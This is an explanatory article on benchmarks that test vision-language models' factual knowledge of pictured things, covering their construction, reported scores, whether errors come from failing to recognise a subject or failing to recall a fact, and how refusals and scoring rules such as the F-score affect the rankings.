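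Pictures must be real and unaltered, and must not contain text that reveals the answer. Otherwise, a model could name a station by reading the sign over its door. But the rule covers only text that gives away the answer itself. If the question asks when the station opened, the sign could apparently stay, and the model would not have to recognise the building.

GPT-4 checked each question first. Two annotators then reviewed it independently, and the developers discarded it if either found it unsuitable. The annotators had to support each answer with at least two web pages, and a third expert decided when their answers differed. The pay was about a dollar per question, and the annotation cost about $5,200 in total. The developers also removed 1,108 questions that four large vision-language models, including GPT-4o, all answered correctly.

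The finished benchmark has 1,012 questions in Chinese and 1,013 in English, or 24% of the 8,360 candidates. Many of the other candidates may have been removed for reasons other than quality. The developers took only 200 of DynaMath's 5,000 problems, to keep mathematics from dominating the set. If all 5,000 were among the candidates, the 4,800 left out account for three-quarters of the questions removed. The paper describes no test like OpenAI's, in which a new person answers a random sample of the finished questions, so there is no comparable estimate of how many reference answers are wrong.

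The last step was to write an identifying question, which the paper calls an atomic question, for each entry. For "In what year was the person in the image born?", the atomic question is "Who is the person in the image?" Models proposed answers to these questions, and annotators corrected them.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the share of SimpleVQA questions that some leading models answered correctly. The 2025 scores come from the original paper. The 2026 scores without search come from the *Seed2.0* results page of ByteDance, the Chinese company that makes the Seed models. The scores with search come from *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026), an announcement by StepFun, another Chinese developer.

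| Model | Year | Search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | no | 47.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | no | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | no | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | no | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | no | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | no | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | no | 70.5% |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April version) | 2026 | no | 72.7% |
| GLM 5V Turbo | 2026 | yes | 78.2% |
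| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | yes | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | yes | 79.1% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 2026 | yes | 79.2% |

With 2,025 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 2025 results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B are close to a tie. In the same paper, GPT-4o's F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those it attempted, was highest for questions about quantity and position (61.8) and lowest for those about art and culture (35.1).

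Some models did much better in one language than the other. Doubao-vision-pro-128k, an earlier ByteDance model, answered 51.1% of the Chinese questions correctly but only 28.5% of the English ones. This gap reflects differences in subject and question type as well as language, because the two sets of questions draw on different datasets and are not translations of each other. For example, the DynaMath problems are all in English and could make up as much as a fifth of the English questions.

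Google's faster models gained almost 16 points from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's models gained about nine from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which scored well below the other 2026 models. ByteDance's results do not separate wrong answers from refusals, so GPT-5.4's low score may be due to more wrong answers or more refusals. GPT-5.4 also scored lowest of the six models listed on WorldVQA, another test of visual knowledge.

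With search, four models from four companies score within one point of each other. StepFun says it trained its model to use visual search to make up for the knowledge that a model of its size lacks, and it scores about the same as much larger ones. Search is useful for someone who wants a system that answers correctly, but SimpleVQA with search can no longer rank these four models. The benchmark's pictures may also help a search tool more than a user's own photographs would. Some of them came from search engines, so a reverse image search may lead straight to the page where the annotator found the answer.

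Many researchers now use SimpleVQA mainly to test search. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) includes it among six benchmarks for a model that searches the web. Published scores do not always cover the same questions. *VSearcher* (2026) uses a random sample of 180 English questions, so a score of 70% has a sampling error of about 3.4 points. Even without search, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.2% in the original paper and 47.5% in tests by Narayan and colleagues.

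The best SimpleVQA scores without search still leave room for improvement, but at least one developer has switched to a different test. ByteDance's results for its next model family, *Seed2.1*, list only WorldVQA under visual knowledge. The top WorldVQA score in those results is 53.0%, about 20 points below the best result on SimpleVQA.

### SimpleVQA without the pictures

SimpleVQA's developers gave eight models the questions without the images to check that the images were needed to answer them. The table shows six of the results.

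| Model | Correct | No answer given | Correct among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.1% | 36.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 7.6% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.1% | 31.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.2% | 63.2% | 14.2% |
| o1-preview | 3.7% | 74.2% | 14.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0% | 90.8% | 21.9% |

GPT-4o kept about 11% of its normal score, while leading models kept 70–80% of theirs in the tests by Asadi and colleagues. The direct-answer format explains part of the difference.

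As on MMStar, refusals lower the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest score in the table, but it was right more often than any other model when it did answer. If GPT-4o and Claude had answered every question and been right as often as they were on the ones they did answer, they would have scored about 14% and 22%. These estimates are probably too high, since a model is more likely to answer when the wording contains useful clues. Even so, they are less than half the two models' scores with the pictures.

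The developers point to DeepSeek-R1's ability to guess. Its willingness to answer cannot fully explain its score, because Qwen-Max and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered more questions and got fewer right. These models are now old, so anyone who relies on SimpleVQA today should repeat the check with current ones.

### Tracing the errors on 569 questions

SimpleVQA's developers also tried to separate failures of recognition from failures of recall. They selected 569 entries where the identifying question differs from the original one, as it does for a person's year of birth. They then put three questions to each of three leading LVLMs:

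- the original question;
- the identifying question on its own;
- the original question with the identity supplied.

Four language models received only the original question with the identity supplied, and no picture. These are the shares of correct answers.

| Model | Original question | Identifying question | Original with identity supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 56.9% | 61.7% |
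| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 55.4% | 55.7% | 70.0% |
| o1-preview, no picture | – | – | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no picture | – | – | 55.0% |
| Qwen-Max, no picture | – | – | 54.8% |
| o1-mini, no picture | – | – | 51.5% |

Supplying the identity raised GPT-4o's score by about five points and InternVL's by almost 15. GPT-4o still got 38% of the questions wrong and InternVL 30%, and the developers attribute these errors to missing knowledge. Given the name but no picture, o1-preview did slightly better than GPT-4o. This supports the developers' explanation, at least for most of the questions, because a model seems to need little else from the image once it has the name.

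The developers conclude that the LVLMs' knowledge is slightly better than their visual understanding, which fits the higher scores in the last column. But the scores for the original and identifying questions are very close, which is a problem for this interpretation.

If a model can answer the original question only by recognising the thing in the picture, it must also get the identifying question right whenever it gets the original one right. Its score on the original questions therefore can't be higher than its score on the identifying ones. Out of 569 questions of each kind, GPT-4o's percentages correspond to 320 correct answers on the original questions and 324 on the identifying ones. If recognition was necessary, GPT-4o knew the required fact about 320 of the 324 things it recognised, or 99%. For InternVL, the figure is 315 out of 317.

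The scores with the identity supplied make this hard to believe. GPT-4o answered 351 questions correctly in that condition. If these include the 320 it could already answer, supplying the identity helped with only 31 of the other 249, or 12%. GPT-4o would then be able to give the fact for almost everything it recognised and for very little else. Models are more likely both to recognise famous things and to answer questions about them correctly, so some difference is natural, but fame is unlikely to explain a drop from 99% to 12%.

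More likely, the models answered some original questions without being able to answer the identifying ones. Examples in the developers' instructions for writing identifying questions suggest how. In one, the original question asks which dynasty some relics belong to, and the identifying question asks what the artefact is. A model could date a vase by its style without knowing what the vase is called. In another, the original question describes a film scene at length and then asks who directed the film. The identifying question asks only which film the picture comes from, without the description that might have helped a model recognise it. Models can also guess the answer to an original question correctly.

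A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose GPT-4o knew the facts about 61.7% of the things it recognised, the same rate as for all 569 entries when it was told the identity. If it had to recognise each thing and then recall the fact, it would score 0.569 × 0.617, or about 35%. It actually scored 56.2%, so the other 21 points would have to come from style, hints in the question or luck. Models tend to know more about the things they recognise, however, so these shortcuts probably contribute less than this estimate.

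The totals don't show how often GPT-4o answered both the original and the identifying question correctly. It could have done so for as few as 75 entries (320 + 324 − 569) or as many as 320. Testers would need to count the entries where the model got the original question right and the identifying question wrong. If there are many, either a model can answer the original question without recognizing what the image shows, or the reference answer to the identifying question is too strict.

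The results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B fit better with the idea that a model must recognise what is in the image to answer the original question. It got 294 original questions and 339 identifying questions right, so if that idea is correct, it knew the fact for at most 87% of the things it recognised. Cao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer drop with *Video SimpleQA*, a similar benchmark for video. The 33 models they tested did much worse on questions with several steps than on the same steps asked separately. The main obstacle was the first step, recognising the object or event.

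The 569 entries also do not represent SimpleVQA as a whole. GPT-4o scored 56.2% on them and 47.2% on the full benchmark, although the paper calls them difficult. If both figures come from comparable runs, it scored about 44% on the other 1,456 questions. The difference is almost the same for InternVL. The other questions, which include mathematics problems and questions that ask only for the name of the thing in the picture, were harder on average for these two models than the questions that ask for a further fact.

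## Telling a failure to recognise from a failure to recall

SimpleVQA includes identification questions for 569 of its entries, written to trace errors. Two other benchmarks from 2025, VisualSimpleQA and ChineseSimpleVQA, have a second question for every picture. The questions in WorldVQA, from 2026, ask only for names.

A tester can ask three questions about one picture, such as ChineseSimpleVQA's photograph of the Munich Olympic Stadium. The questions are what the building is, when "this building" hosted the World Cup final (1974), and when the Munich Olympic Stadium hosted it. A model that gets only the second question wrong can recognise the stadium and recall the year, but has failed to connect the two.

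The benchmarks differ in which of these questions they include. PopVQA, a dataset Cohen and colleagues built to study such errors, includes all three.

| Benchmark | Name, from the picture | Fact, from the picture | Fact, with the name given |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualSimpleQA | no | yes | yes |
| ChineseSimpleVQA | yes | yes | no |
| WorldVQA | yes | no | no |
| SimpleVQA (569 entries) | yes | yes | yes |
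| PopVQA | yes | yes | yes |

### VisualSimpleQA: the same question with and without the name

VisualSimpleQA, by Wang and colleagues, has 500 questions, each with a picture version and a text-only version. One picture is a street scene with a large billboard, and the question is in which year the advertised brand announced its commitment to precious metals (1957). The text-only version names the brand, Piaget. Another picture is of two ornate chairs, and the question is in which city their style originated (Paris). The text-only version names the style, Rococo.

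For 300 of the questions, the annotators took a picture from OK-VQA or V*, a visual search benchmark, and wrote a question about it. For the other 200, they wrote the text-only question first, then looked online for a suitable picture, to reduce the chance that models had already trained on it. They recorded a web page as evidence for each answer, and two checkers reviewed every question.

Wang and colleagues treat the score on the text-only questions as a measure of what the language model knows. To assess the visual part, they calculate the share of that score that a model loses when it has to work from the picture:

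relative degradation = (text score − image score) / text score

GPT-4o answered 77.6% of the text-only questions correctly and 67.6% of the image questions, so its relative degradation is 10.0 / 77.6 = 12.9%. The table gives results as percentages for seven of the 15 models, on the full benchmark and on a subset of 129 hard questions.

| Model | Text | Image | Relative degradation | Text, hard | Image, hard | Relative degradation, hard |
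|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 67.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4 | 61.4 | 20.7 | 54.3 | 37.2 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8 | 64.0 | 12.1 | 47.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4 | 51.2 | 19.2 | 38.8 | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| Molmo-72B | 64.4 | 46.6 | 27.6 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 53.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 17.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 50.0 | 40.8 | 18.4 | 24.0 | 20.2 | 15.8 |

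The two scores together can show where a new model has improved, while an ordinary benchmark would show only the gain on image questions. Qwen2-VL-72B, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 62.0% on the text-only questions and 37.0% on the image questions. The newer model scored only 1.4 points higher on the text-only questions but 14.2 points higher on the image questions, so nearly all of its improvement on this benchmark came from using the image better.

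Wang and colleagues stress the need for better visual recognition, but in their results missing facts accounted for more errors than failed recognition in every model compared. The comparison leaves out QVQ-72B, which refused so many of the text-only questions that the researchers did not calculate its degradation. GPT-4o missed 22.4% of the questions even when given the name of the thing pictured, and its accuracy fell by another 10.0 points without the name. For the weakest model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the figures were 56.8% and 18.4 points. These drops in accuracy understate failures of recognition, because a model that doesn't know a fact may also have failed to recognise the thing in the picture.

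Refusals can distort relative degradation. On the hard questions, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision has the lowest degradation of the seven models, which makes it look better at recognition than GPT-4o. But it refused 51.2% of the text-only questions, and its text score was so low that there was little room for it to drop. The researchers left out QVQ-72B on the full set because it refused 44.8%, a smaller share.

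In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the newer, smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 51.2% on the image questions, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B in the table, although the paper used a different judge model.

### What makes a VisualSimpleQA question hard

Wang and colleagues give each question a difficulty score *D* between 0 and 1, the average of five numbers:

*D* = [(1 − *R*) + (1 − *P*) + *F* + *N* + (1 − *K*)] / 5

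- *R* is the resolution of the picture, scaled so that the lowest in the benchmark is 0 and the highest is 1.
- *P* is the share of the picture that the relevant part covers.
- *F* is 1 if the model has to identify something specific, such as a person, character, organisation, place, scientific concept or artwork. It is 0 if a general kind, such as "panda", is enough.
- *N* is 1 if the picture contains no text that helps to identify the thing.
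- *K* is the popularity of the required fact, as estimated by GPT-4o.

Suppose a cartoon character covers a tenth of a fairly small picture (*R* = 0.2) with no helpful text, and the fact has a popularity of 0.6. Then *D* = (0.8 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.82. The hard subset contains the questions that score at least 0.7, so it includes this one. If the character's name appeared in the picture, *D* would fall to 0.62 and the question would be left out of the subset.

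Only one of the five numbers concerns the fact itself, so a question about a general kind of thing, with helpful text in the picture, can score at most 0.6 however obscure the fact is. The hard subset therefore leaves out some questions that are very hard to answer from memory. GPT-4o's popularity ratings also depend partly on what GPT-4o knows, and it is one of the models tested.

Wang and colleagues found that the questions GPT-4o failed tended to have higher visual and factual difficulty scores than those it answered correctly. But the subset of hard image questions is too small to separate the leading models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 48 of the 129 questions correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 49, while an accuracy near 37% on that many questions has a sampling error of about four points.

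### ChineseSimpleVQA: first the name, then the fact

ChineseSimpleVQA, by Gu and colleagues at Alibaba, has 1,100 pictures, each with a first question about what it shows and a second about a fact related to that subject. For a picture of a blue starfish, the questions are what the animal is and which phylum it belongs to (echinoderms). For a picture of a tornado, the second question is which scale classifies the strength of such disasters (the Fujita scale).

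The pictures cover eight topics: nature; sciences; engineering; humanities and society; modern architecture; ancient architecture; geography and meteorology; and life, culture and art. Gu and colleagues divide these into 56 subtopics, but the subtopics average only 20 pictures each, and mathematics has five, so scores by topic are more useful. The ten best models did relatively well on modern architecture, engineering and science and worse on nature, where questions often require specialist knowledge.

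The researchers collected 6,546 pictures with accompanying text from the Chinese version of Wikipedia's "Picture of the Day". GPT-4o wrote one question asking what the main object in the picture is and a second about that object, based on the text. It then merged the two into a question that refers only to the picture. After automatic checks and a filter that removed easy questions, 23 annotators reviewed the rest, correcting or discarding questions where needed. Prominent Wikipedia pictures are likely to be in many models' training data, often next to a caption that names the subject.

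These are some of the 35 models' results.

| Model | Identification question | Knowledge question |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 79.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 37.2% | 46.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 36.2% | 41.1% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified the same share of the pictures, but Gemini's score on the knowledge questions was seven percentage points higher. Its advantage must come from what happens after recognition, or from answering without recognising the subject exactly.

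To find out whether recognition or recall causes more errors, Gu and colleagues took the knowledge questions that each model had failed and checked whether it had identified the object. Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1-preview, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-VL-Max had each identified the object correctly in more than half of the questions they failed. Weaker models more often failed to identify it.

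But a model can sometimes answer a knowledge question without identifying the object correctly. Of the 35 models, 16 scored higher on the knowledge questions than on the identification questions. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B scored nine points higher, so it must have answered at least 9% of the knowledge questions without naming the object correctly. Gu and colleagues explain this with a picture of a spider. A model that gives the family (Thomisidae) when the expected answer is the species (*Misumena vatia*) fails the identification question. It can still answer a question about the order, because the family and the species both belong to Araneae. A model that recognises only "a spider" could also answer that question.

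The same problem affects SimpleVQA's identifying questions. Question writers can reduce it by asking for facts that differ between similar things, such as the year a stadium hosted a final, rather than facts that similar things share, such as the taxonomic order of spiders.

The published set also leaves out the middle question from GPT-4o's three steps, the one that names the object. Without it, a tester cannot tell whether a model that identified the stadium but got the year wrong lacked the fact or failed to connect it with the picture. A tester could easily restore the missing question by inserting the answer to the first question into the second.

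For video, Cao and colleagues' Video SimpleQA also asks the steps of longer questions separately.

### WorldVQA: names only

Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldVQA*, avoid the problem of mixed causes by testing recognition alone. The researchers work at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Their benchmark has 3,500 questions, 64% in English and 36% in Chinese, in nine categories:

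- nature and environment
- locations and architecture
- culture, arts and crafts
- objects and products
- vehicles and transport
- entertainment, media and games
- brands and logos
- sport
- notable people

A typical question asks for the scientific name of a species. The researchers excluded questions that require arithmetic, a second fact or reading text in the picture, and rejected pictures with labels or watermarks that give away the answer. The name must be as specific as the reference answer, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise. The researchers instruct models to give as much detail as possible, which encourages a model that can name the breed to do so.

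In one check for pictures that models may have memorised, software converted each picture into a list of numbers and compared it with the lists for images in LAION and Common Crawl, two huge public collections of web data. If the similarity reached 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, the researchers replaced the picture with a new one from a video. This removes near-copies of images in those two collections, but developers may have trained their models on other images.

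The researchers also checked the answers in two ways. They used Gemini 3 Pro to assess whether each picture was clear enough to support its answer and rule out alternatives. A person who had not seen the answer then tried the question, and the researchers reviewed every case where that person's response differed from the given answer.

The table shows overall accuracy for some of the models in the paper.

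| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% |

These scores exclude questions about notable people because several commercial models refuse to identify them. The remaining 3,000 questions give a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so the 1.1-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 is too small to show which is better.

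Moonshot's Kimi model scores near the top of the company's own benchmark. The researchers used GPT and Kimi models to suggest further entities for some categories, which could have favoured entities that Kimi can answer questions about. The benchmark's Chinese content is a less likely explanation, because Qwen3-VL-235B and Zhipu's GLM-4.6V, also from Chinese developers, scored 23.5% and 19.0%.

Zhou and colleagues' results by category only partly support their description of models as strong on popular culture and weak on nature and on arts and crafts. Most models did well on sport and brands, but for 10 of the 16 models, entertainment was the weakest of the eight categories that count towards the overall score. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had an F-score of 29.0 on entertainment and 32.5 on nature.

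### Rarity, and what naming predicts

To find out why some questions are harder than others, Zhou and colleagues graded each question by how many of five leading models answered it correctly. They discarded questions that all five got right and removed some of the other easy ones, so the overall scores are lower than on a random sample of the original questions. They then looked up how common each entity's name is in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, an open collection of web images and captions. Most names in the easy group were very common. Names tended to be rarer in the medium group and rarer still in the hard group.

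The researchers conclude that the hard questions are hard because of rare entities rather than ambiguous pictures. The trend is what one would expect if models learn names from web captions. But rare things may also be harder to tell apart. Someone who has never compared two similar moths may need a much better photograph to distinguish them than to recognise the Eiffel Tower. The human checks make unclear pictures a less likely cause, but they don't show whether models haven't learned the names of rare things or can't tell those things apart.

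Scores have risen moderately since the paper. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 51.0% for Kimi K3, averaged over five runs in which the model had to answer every question. Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3% and left only 2.1% of the questions unanswered, so forcing it to guess would probably have added about one point. The site also lists 49.4% for a Meta model, but that model could use tools, so its score is not a test of memory. Both scores are below the 53.0% in ByteDance's Seed2.1 results. Small models remain far behind. Min and colleagues measured 17.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and 20.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, using only the English questions.

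Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether a model that names things correctly will also do well on more complex tasks, which matters to anyone using WorldVQA to choose a model. Min and colleagues provide some evidence that the two abilities are linked. They trained both small Qwen models only to name what a picture shows, using entities that did not appear in the tests. The models' average scores on three sets of knowledge questions, including those from VisualSimpleQA, rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points.

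The same experiments also show that a naming test can miss most of a larger model's advantage. Before this training, the 9B model scored 5.0 points higher than the 4B model at naming the pictures in ViQuAE, the set of illustrated trivia questions. It scored 11.3 points higher on the trivia questions about those pictures.

### Why a model that knows a fact can fail to state it

VisualSimpleQA's relative degradation mixes failures to recognise with failures to recall, because models often can't use a fact about a subject even when they have recognised it, as Ashok and colleagues found. For PopVQA, Cohen and colleagues first asked each model to name well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos. They then asked for facts about the ones it had named, once with the name in the question and once with only the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 45.3% with the name and 27.6% with the picture, while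 Qwen2-VL scored 47.6% and 43.3%.

A common mistake was to name the person in the picture when the question was about, for example, that person's spouse. The model had evidently recognised the person but did not identify the spouse. Sometimes the picture helped, as when a French team shirt suggested which language an athlete speaks.

To see when recognition happens inside the model, the researchers ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on two pictures and asked it to name the subject. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations for the first picture with those for the second. When they did this in an early layer, the model named the second subject. From about layer 20 of 32, it still named the first. By the time the identity had passed from the picture to the text, few layers were left for finding a fact. In two related models, the switch came at layers 17 and 24.

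Venhoff and colleagues tested this explanation by supplying LLaVA models with the missing information. They chose questions that the underlying language model answered correctly from text but the LLaVA model got wrong from the picture. They recorded the output of the language model's early layers as it processed the name, then copied that output into the LLaVA model as it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the errors on average. Copying the same output to random positions corrected 16%, so much of the effect did not depend on where the output was placed. The result supports the idea that the early layers matter, but most of the errors remained.

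In a separate test, the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify a pictured object from each layer's activations. In three LLaVA models, the classifiers worked well only from the middle layers on. They worked from the first layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy when they work from pictures.

The gap extends beyond obscure facts to simple arithmetic. Ashok and colleagues showed models a handwritten digit and asked them to add a number to it, such as 17. Accuracy averaged 98.7% when the digit was in the text and 31.3% when it was in the picture. They selected the questions as in their other tests, which favours the text version because the models had already passed a test with the digit written out, but that can hardly explain a difference of 67 points.

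A model can partly avoid the problem by writing down the name before it recalls the fact. Venhoff and colleagues asked models to describe the relevant things in the picture before answering. GPT-4o's score rose from 73% to 79%, the same as its text-only score with similar instructions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 28% to 43% and Pixtral-12B from 36% to 48%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%. Testers therefore need to report whether a model could reason before answering. If they ask for only a year, they may conclude that a model lacks a fact it would have given after writing "This is the Munich Olympic Stadium."

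### Which step fails more often

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions from PopVQA and species questions from Encyclopedic-VQA. They removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank white image, then sorted the rest by a series of checks.

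The researchers first checked whether the model recognised the entity. For a picture of a pale tussock moth, the model had to say yes when asked whether the picture showed one, and no to three other names from the same group. If the model passed but answered the factual question wrongly, the researchers repeated that question with the name included. The table shows the range across the four models.

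| Outcome | PopVQA | Species questions |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognised it, but needed the name to give the fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Recognised it, but failed even with the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

Missing facts were by far the most common problem. When a model recognised the entity but still answered wrongly, supplying the entity's name corrected only about 17–36% of the errors.

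Min and colleagues studied four newer models, with 9 to 30 billion parameters, that reason at length before they answer. They tested the models on 1,257 ViQuAE questions and used a judge model to check the reasoning behind each wrong answer. In 76.3% of these cases, the model had identified the wrong entity. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Giving the name would therefore have corrected at least 65% of all their errors (0.763 × 0.849).

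The two studies define recognition differently, and the yes-or-no check is much easier than naming the moth unaided. A model that can tell a moth from a randomly chosen beetle or bee may pass without identifying which moth it is, and Vo and colleagues note that such a model may represent the entity too vaguely to answer a factual question. A stricter check would move some errors into the first row, but those errors would still involve a failure to recall the fact, because the models failed those questions even when given the name.

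The choice of facts probably matters more. ViQuAE's trivia questions often contain clues to the subject. Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.9% of them correctly but could name only 41.6% of the subjects from the pictures alone. Adding the subject's name to such a question often makes the answer easy to recall. Where a particular moth lives is much less widely known, and a model may never have learned it. The newer models may also have learned more facts, and because they write out their reasoning, they can write the name before they try to recall the fact.

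Even for these newer models, failing to recognise something doesn't always mean that they have never learned what it looks like. Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in some attempts but not others, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning just before its first wrong guess. One useful clue was that two keys lie beside a bearded man in a painting, since keys are the traditional attribute of Saint Peter. Such clues raised accuracy by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1 points. The researchers had kept only clues from which another model could name the subject without the picture, so each clue came close to giving the answer in words. They found such a clue for only 30.4% of the questions in WorldVQA. Qwen3.5-4B named 25.9% of the subjects correctly on those questions and 13.9% on the rest.

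## Scoring short answers: refusals, confidence, judge models and difficulty filters

A model that cannot name the moth in a photograph can guess or say that it doesn't know. The percentage of correct answers counts a wrong guess the same as an admission of ignorance, although only the wrong guess can mislead someone. Testers who want to distinguish the two need more than one number and a consistent way to grade thousands of written replies.

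### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

SimpleVQA and WorldVQA use the same three grades as SimpleQA, the text-only benchmark by Wei and colleagues:

- A correct answer contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- An incorrect answer contradicts the reference, even if the model adds that it is unsure.
- A reply counts as not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. "I don't know" is the simplest case.

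Two further measures combine these grades:

correct given attempted = correct / (correct + incorrect)

F-score = 2 × correct × correct given attempted / (correct + correct given attempted)

"Correct given attempted" is the share of the questions a model attempts that it answers correctly. The F-score is the harmonic mean of that share and the share of all questions answered correctly, so it lies closer to the lower of the two.

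On *SimpleVQA*, GPT-4o answered 47.2% of the questions correctly and 45.0% incorrectly, and did not attempt 7.8%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted, called "correct given attempted", is 47.2 / (47.2 + 45.0) = 51.2%. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of 47.2% and 51.2%, which is 2 × 47.2 × 51.2 / (47.2 + 51.2) = 49.1%.

The choice of measure matters more when models refuse at different rates. This table gives Zhou and colleagues' WorldVQA results for two OpenAI models, in per cent. The incorrect share is 100 minus the other two grades.

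| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 59.2 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 66.6 | 5.4 | 29.5 | 28.7 |

GPT-5.2 leads by 3.5 points on correct answers but by only 0.2 points on correct given attempted, so most of its lead comes from attempting more questions. If GPT-5.1 had attempted as many questions as GPT-5.2 and kept its own success rate, it would have scored 27.7%. That estimate is too high if GPT-5.1 declined the questions it was least likely to get right, in which case GPT-5.2's factual knowledge is somewhat better.

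About 71% of the answers GPT-5.1 gave were wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a conservative model that answers only when it is certain, but that error rate means it is conservative only compared with other models.

### What the F-score rewards

Wei and colleagues point out a weakness of the F-score: a model can always expect to raise it by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. The real threshold is lower. If a model answers *c* of *N* questions correctly and attempts *a* of them, the F-score simplifies to

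F = 2*c* / (*N* + *a*)

An extra guess adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score (*c* / (*N* + *a*)). For GPT-4o on SimpleVQA, that means any guess with a better than 25% chance of being right.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and declines 20. Its F-score is 80 / 180 = 44.4%. If it then guesses on those 20 and gets six right, its F-score rises to 46%, although it has given 14 more wrong answers.

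Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −*p* for an incorrect answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *p* / (1 + *p*), which is 50% for *p* = 1 and 90% for *p* = 9. The choice of *p* is somewhat arbitrary, but it can reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do. The choice can also change a ranking. GPT-5.1 scores better than GPT-5.2 on WorldVQA if *p* is above about 0.47, because GPT-5.2's extra attempts added about two wrong answers for every right one.

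Another option is to forbid refusals. Scores then don't depend on how willing a model is to answer, but models also get no credit for admitting ignorance. Kimi K3 scored 51.0% on the version of WorldVQA that forbids refusals, and the best of the models compared with it on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page scored 56.7%.

### Refusals to name people

WorldVQA's overall scores leave out its 500 questions about notable people, which several commercial models refused to answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute these refusals to privacy and safety rules, so a refusal does not show that the model failed to recognise the person.

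Including these questions would have changed the ranking. If Gemini 3 Pro had refused all 500, its accuracy would have fallen from 47.4% to 40.6%. Kimi K2.5, which answered such questions with an F-score of 50.9, would have led by about six points instead of trailing by one. Excluding questions about people makes the comparison fairer, but the overall score then doesn't measure how well a model recognises them.

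SimpleVQA keeps its questions about people, in a category called "Person & Emotion" that makes up 13.6% of the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 29.7 in this category, its lowest of nine, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had 55.0. Their average F-scores over the other eight categories, weighted by size, are about 53.5 for Claude and 54.2 for Gemini, so this category accounts for most of the 3.5-point gap between their overall F-scores. Refusals are a likely cause of Claude's low score, although it may also have recognised fewer people.

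### Stated confidence

Zhou and colleagues also asked models for a best guess together with a confidence between 0 and 100%. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers to which it assigns 75% confidence. To measure how far a model is from this ideal, testers sort its answers into bins by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

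Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number, and the last part is the gap between the bin's accuracy and its average stated confidence.

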